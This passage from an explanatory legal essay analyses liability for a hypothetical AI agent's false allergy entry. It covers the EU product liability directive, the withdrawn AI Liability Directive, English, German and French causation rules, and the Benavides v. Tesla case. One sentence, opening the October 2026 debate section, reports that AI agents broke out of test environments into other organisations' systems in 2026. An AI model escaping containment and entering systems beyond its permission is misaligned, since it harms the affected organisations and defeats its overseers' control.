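**The April update introduced the defect.** An update in April can't have caused an error in January, so suppose instead that the agent recorded the allergy correctly in January, and the updated agent overwrote it with a false entry in May. The supplier could prove that the product was safe when it went on sale in March 2027, but Article 11(2) removes that defence for defects caused by updates within the supplier's control.

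If the same supplier provided both models, the patient may not need to prove which one was defective, because the supplier is liable either way. Which model was defective could still matter for the expiry period and for any claim against the developer of the underlying model.

Whether the update was a substantial modification would matter much more if the agent had gone on sale in 2025. If it was, the new directive would apply to the modified agent. Otherwise the 1985 directive would apply, which has a similar defence for defects that arise later but no exception for software updates. The supplier would therefore have a reason to describe the update as minor.

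The nurse could have caught the error, but the nurse is a third party, so that omission doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the patient. The supplier may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, but only if national law allows it.

The supplier might instead argue that the agent was never defective, because it was sold for use with a human check. This argument is difficult to make because, under the recitals, a product's expected use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration, and warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe. A message telling nurses to check every entry would probably not be enough if the supplier knew that they had 200 entries to sign. The argument would be stronger if the agent displayed the allergy letter beside the entry and made the nurse confirm that they matched.

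Strict liability makes the nurse less likely to become a "liability sink", because the patient can recover in full from the supplier without proving that the nurse did anything wrong.

### National laws and criticisms

At least four member states had adopted national laws by early December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the law was published on 27 October.

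Other countries were further behind. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee had backed a new law, with a vote planned for 25 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The law's proposed starting date was 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late. In its late-summer review, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

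A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline for doing so, a patient there might have to rely on older rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Article 3 prevents countries from making the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. Countries may vary the state-of-the-art defence, which Finland excludes and Hungary restricts for medicines. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), who write for lawyers defending manufacturers, object that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", a change the directive doesn't expressly permit. This may make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumptions in Article 10(4). The three expect claimants to sue in whichever country has the most favourable rules. This is a reasonable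 worry for companies, although it is partly about national drafting rather than the directive.

Manufacturers also face new risks. Reed Smith warns that companies may have to disclose messages from their in-house lawyers, which many member states don't treat as privileged. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that build software. A small supplier could be liable for a serious injury even if it tested its product carefully. The usual answer is that the supplier can insure against that risk and include the cost in its prices, whereas a patient can't.

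Claimants also have reasons to complain. The EU chose not to reverse the burden of proof, so a patient with little evidence must still make the claim plausible to get disclosure and then, to benefit from Article 10(4), show that a defect or causal link is likely. A supplier that keeps few records may be in a better position than one that keeps many, unless a safety law required the records. The ten-year limit can also extinguish a claim before the injury occurs.

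Article 2 preserves other claims under national law. A patient whose product liability claim has expired, or who wants compensation from the hospital, can still sue for negligence. The patient would have to prove fault without the help that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have provided.

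## Fault-based liability after the EU withdrew its AI directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue a person or company whose fault led an AI system to cause harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims now depend mainly on national law.

### What the patient has to prove

A fault claim generally requires proof of damage, a careless or deliberate act or omission, and a causal link between the two. The January agent can't be at fault in law, so the patient has to find human carelessness connected to the false entry. The supplier might have released the agent without testing it on scanned letters. The nurse signed the entry without checking it, and the hospital may have given the nurse more entries than anyone could check. The patient would probably sue the hospital for the nurse's failure to check the entry and for its own carelessness.

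The claim against the supplier depends on a chain of events:

careless testing → false entry → penicillin → allergic reaction

The last link should be easy to prove, because the reaction is in the medical notes and doctors can test for the allergy. The link from the entry to the penicillin is harder, because the patient has to show that the second model or the staff relied on that field and not on something the patient told them in September.

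The patient would probably find it hardest to prove that careless testing caused the false entry. This would require showing that proper tests would have exposed the fault, that the supplier would then have fixed it, and that the improved agent would have read this letter correctly. By September the supplier has replaced the model and may have deleted the logs.

Delay also makes carelessness harder to prove. Courts judge people by what they knew or should have known at the time, so the patient needs the supplier's test results from before January. The case against the nurse may depend on what the screen showed and how many entries were waiting on one day eight months earlier, which the nurse has little reason to remember.

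### Disclosure and a presumption

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have given claimants two kinds of help. The first, under Article 3, was that courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose or preserve evidence. An injured person with a plausible claim could have applied for such an order before suing if the company had refused a request for the evidence.

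Courts could also have ordered disclosure from a provider or user that the claimant was not suing, once the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. A patient suing the supplier might therefore have obtained the record of the nurse's sign-off from the hospital. The new product liability directive doesn't guarantee that access.

If a defendant disobeyed the order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. But Article 3 covered only evidence that a company still had about a high-risk system. It would not have helped the patient if the January agent counted as ordinary office software.

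Article 4 contained a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. It had three conditions:

1. The claimant proves the fault, or the court presumes it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault must breach a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
2. It is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
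3. The claimant proves that the output caused the damage.

In an injury claim against the provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements would have counted, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not have been enough. A user of a high-risk system could have been at fault for ignoring the instructions. The defendant could have avoided the presumption of a causal link by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove it. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

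The presumption doesn't fit the nurse's missed check well. If the instructions told staff to compare each entry with its source, the nurse's omission could have been a fault. But the agent wrote the entry before the nurse could check it, so the omission can't have influenced that output. The patient would have had to argue instead that the omission influenced the second model's proposal in September.

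### The link the presumption left out

The presumption connected the fault to the output, but the claimant still had to prove that the output caused the damage. In the hospital case, the eight months of delay come after the output, so the proposal would not have helped the claimant with that part of the chain. The new product liability directive, by contrast, has presumptions that can cover the link between a defect and the damage.

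The Commission stopped there because it wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technology, and the opaque part of the causal chain usually lies between the fault and the output. Courts have long experience of deciding whether a wrong record led to a wrong prescription. This reasoning is weaker when a second AI system acts on the first one's output, because the patient may then have to prove why the second system recommended penicillin.

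The proposal might not have covered the hospital case. Recital 15 excluded damage that follows from a human assessment and a human act when the AI system only provided information or advice. The Commission thought that causation was no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. The supplier could have argued that clinicians made the final decision in September. The patient could have replied that the agent did more than give advice because it wrote a false record, and that causation was hard to prove because the entry had to be traced back to the supplier's testing.

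National law would also have continued to govern most of the questions that delay raises. Recital 10 left countries to define causation, divide liability among several wrongdoers and set time limits for suing.

Still, the proposal had advantages for people whose harm appears late. It would have applied based on when the damage occurred, so it could have covered an agent that went on sale years earlier. It would also have covered any type of damage that national law compensates, which could include discrimination, and protected businesses as well as individuals.

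### How the proposal ended

A study of the proposal that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned appeared in September 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the study recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software. It also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended a regulation on software liability rather than a directive on AI. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would avoid 27 national versions.

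The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), an annex to its work programme, cited "no foreseeable agreement" and left open the possibility of a different proposal. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU.

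In 2022 the Commission had argued the opposite, that countries would adopt conflicting rules if the EU did nothing. Virkkunen had a point, since the proposal set only a minimum and countries could have gone further. But withdrawing the proposal also removed that common minimum, which is unlikely to make national laws more alike.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the withdrawal, and not entirely along party lines. In May 2025 the Internal Market Committee adopted an opinion against the directive by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. It considered the directive redundant alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer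 Protection adopted opinion*. But Axel Voss, the centre-right German who led Parliament's work on the directive, had joined the Italian socialist Brando Benifei in asking the Commission to revive an updated version, Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and eight days later the Parliament published another study. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the study found both directives inadequate and called for a dedicated strict liability regime for high-risk AI. Under such a regime, the patient would not have to prove that the supplier tested the agent carelessly, but would still have to show that the false entry led to the injury. The regime might not cover the January agent, which might not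 be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the decision formal on 6 October. The Parliament could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul it, but in December the Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against suing (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). Bertuzzi's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (2025) attributes the result to centre-right opposition and to progressive members who did not want to harm their case in another lawsuit. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what members thought of the directive itself.

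### The October 2026 debate

The argument resumed after AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a plenary debate on 22 October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable rather than calling the product innovative.

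Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but that national governments had shown "big reluctance" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive cover some aspects of liability.

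The phone charger example supports strict product liability, which the EU has already extended to software. Van Sparrentak's case is stronger for harms that the product liability directive leaves out. If an agent escapes from a test and damages another company's systems, its developer may not have put any product on the market, and the directive doesn't compensate companies for their losses. Reviving the 2022 proposal might not be enough, because its disclosure rules applied to providers and users as the AI Act defines them. Those definitions might not include a company still testing a system.

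Kokalari relies on the AI Act, but Benifei pointed out that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. Síkela's point about national governments is harder to answer, because the Parliament can't pass a directive without them.

### What national law decides

Without the directive, national tort law generally governs fault-based claims over AI, as Baker McKenzie notes. Germany and France treat uncertain causation quite differently. England, although outside the EU, is a useful third comparison.

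Under English law, a claimant has to prove that the breach more likely than not caused the injury, and then normally recovers full damages. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed for five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because the disability would probably have happened anyway.

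German courts require more certainty. The judge must be convinced that the breach caused the initial injury, with enough certainty to silence reasonable doubt but not necessarily to exclude it completely. German law doesn't normally compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. But if a hospital makes a gross treatment error of a kind that could cause the injury, the court presumes that the error caused it unless the hospital proves otherwise. This presumption applies to those who treat patients, so it wouldn't help a patient suing a software supplier.

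When a fault deprives a patient of a chance of avoiding an injury, French courts can compensate the patient for that lost chance by awarding a corresponding fraction of the losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the allergy letter was a poor scan, so even a careful nurse might have misread it. The patient's losses are €90,000. If the nurse's omission was negligent, the hospital would owe roughly these amounts:

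| Chance that a proper check would have prevented the injury | England | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €0 | €0, or €90,000 if the error was gross and the hospital can't disprove causation | €36,000 |
| 60% | €90,000 | €0, or €90,000 on the same conditions | €54,000 |

The German court might consider it a gross error to sign an allergy entry without reading it, but if the hospital gave the nurse 200 entries to sign, the more serious failure may be how the hospital organised the work.

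The French method has an advantage when the same mistake affects many people. If 100 injured patients each had a 40% chance of being saved by a proper check, about 40 of the injuries were avoidable. The French rule would make the hospital pay an amount equal to the losses from 40 injuries, while the English rule would make it pay nothing. But no individual patient receives the right amount under the French rule, because each injury was either avoidable or not. The court also needs a credible percentage, and the data may support only a wide range, such as the 0.4 to 1 calculated earlier.

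### Does a later mistake excuse an earlier one?

A supplier might accept that its agent made the false entry but argue that the nurse's missed check was an *intervening act* that broke the chain of causation. The argument would probably fail in all three countries. English and German courts usually require a later medical mistake to be exceptionally serious before it relieves the person who caused the original problem. In France, each party whose fault contributed to the damage can generally be held liable for all of it.

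*Prendergast v Sam & Dee* (1989), an English case, resembles the hospital example. A doctor's handwriting was so poor that a pharmacist misread a prescription for Amoxil, an antibiotic, as Daonil, a diabetes drug. The patient suffered brain damage. The pharmacist should have noticed clues such as the unusual dose, but the doctor was still liable because the misreading was foreseeable. The court assigned 25% of the responsibility to the doctor and 75% to the pharmacist.

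The hospital could try the same argument about September, claiming that the staff who gave the penicillin broke the link to the nurse's omission. The argument is even less likely to work if the staff reasonably trusted a signed record, since that is how clinicians use allergy records. It would be more plausible if they had ignored the patient's warning about the allergy.

Courts also limit liability for harm that is too *remote* from the breach. English courts ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. German courts ask whether the breach made the harm appreciably more likely and whether the duty was meant to prevent that harm. French courts require a direct and certain link, which a patient can satisfy by showing the certain loss of a chance. An allergy check is meant to prevent allergic reactions, so the eight-month delay would not by itself make the injury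 too remote.

Time limits for suing are also more generous than the product liability directive's ten-year expiry period. In England, a patient normally has three years to sue after learning the key facts, and personal injury claims have no fixed final deadline. Germany also allows three years, counted from the end of the year in which the patient learned or should have learned the facts, up to a limit of 30 years from the harmful act. France allows ten years from when the patient's condition stabilises.

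### How a Florida jury divided responsibility

In the US case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury weighed an earlier design choice against a later human act. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* adds that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the SUV.

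The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages.

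This case shows that a driver's obvious carelessness need not excuse the company that designed the system. Because it was a product liability case, it doesn't show what a claimant would need to prove in a negligence claim. The Shapley value would give each side half the blame if both failures were necessary for the harm, but jurors can also consider how badly each party behaved, and they don't have to explain their percentages with a formula.

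The percentages matter more to victims in Florida than they would in England, Germany or France. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so victims lose the share of any defendant that can't pay. In the three European countries, victims can usually recover the whole amount from either wrongdoer, and the shares mainly affect what the wrongdoers owe each other.

The trial judge upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be responsible for a third of a harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia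 want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, also objects to requiring carmakers to add safety features that are not industry standard. Tesla could escape liability for the design altogether if the court accepts that objection, but the jury's division of responsibility will stand if the court only reduces the punitive damages.
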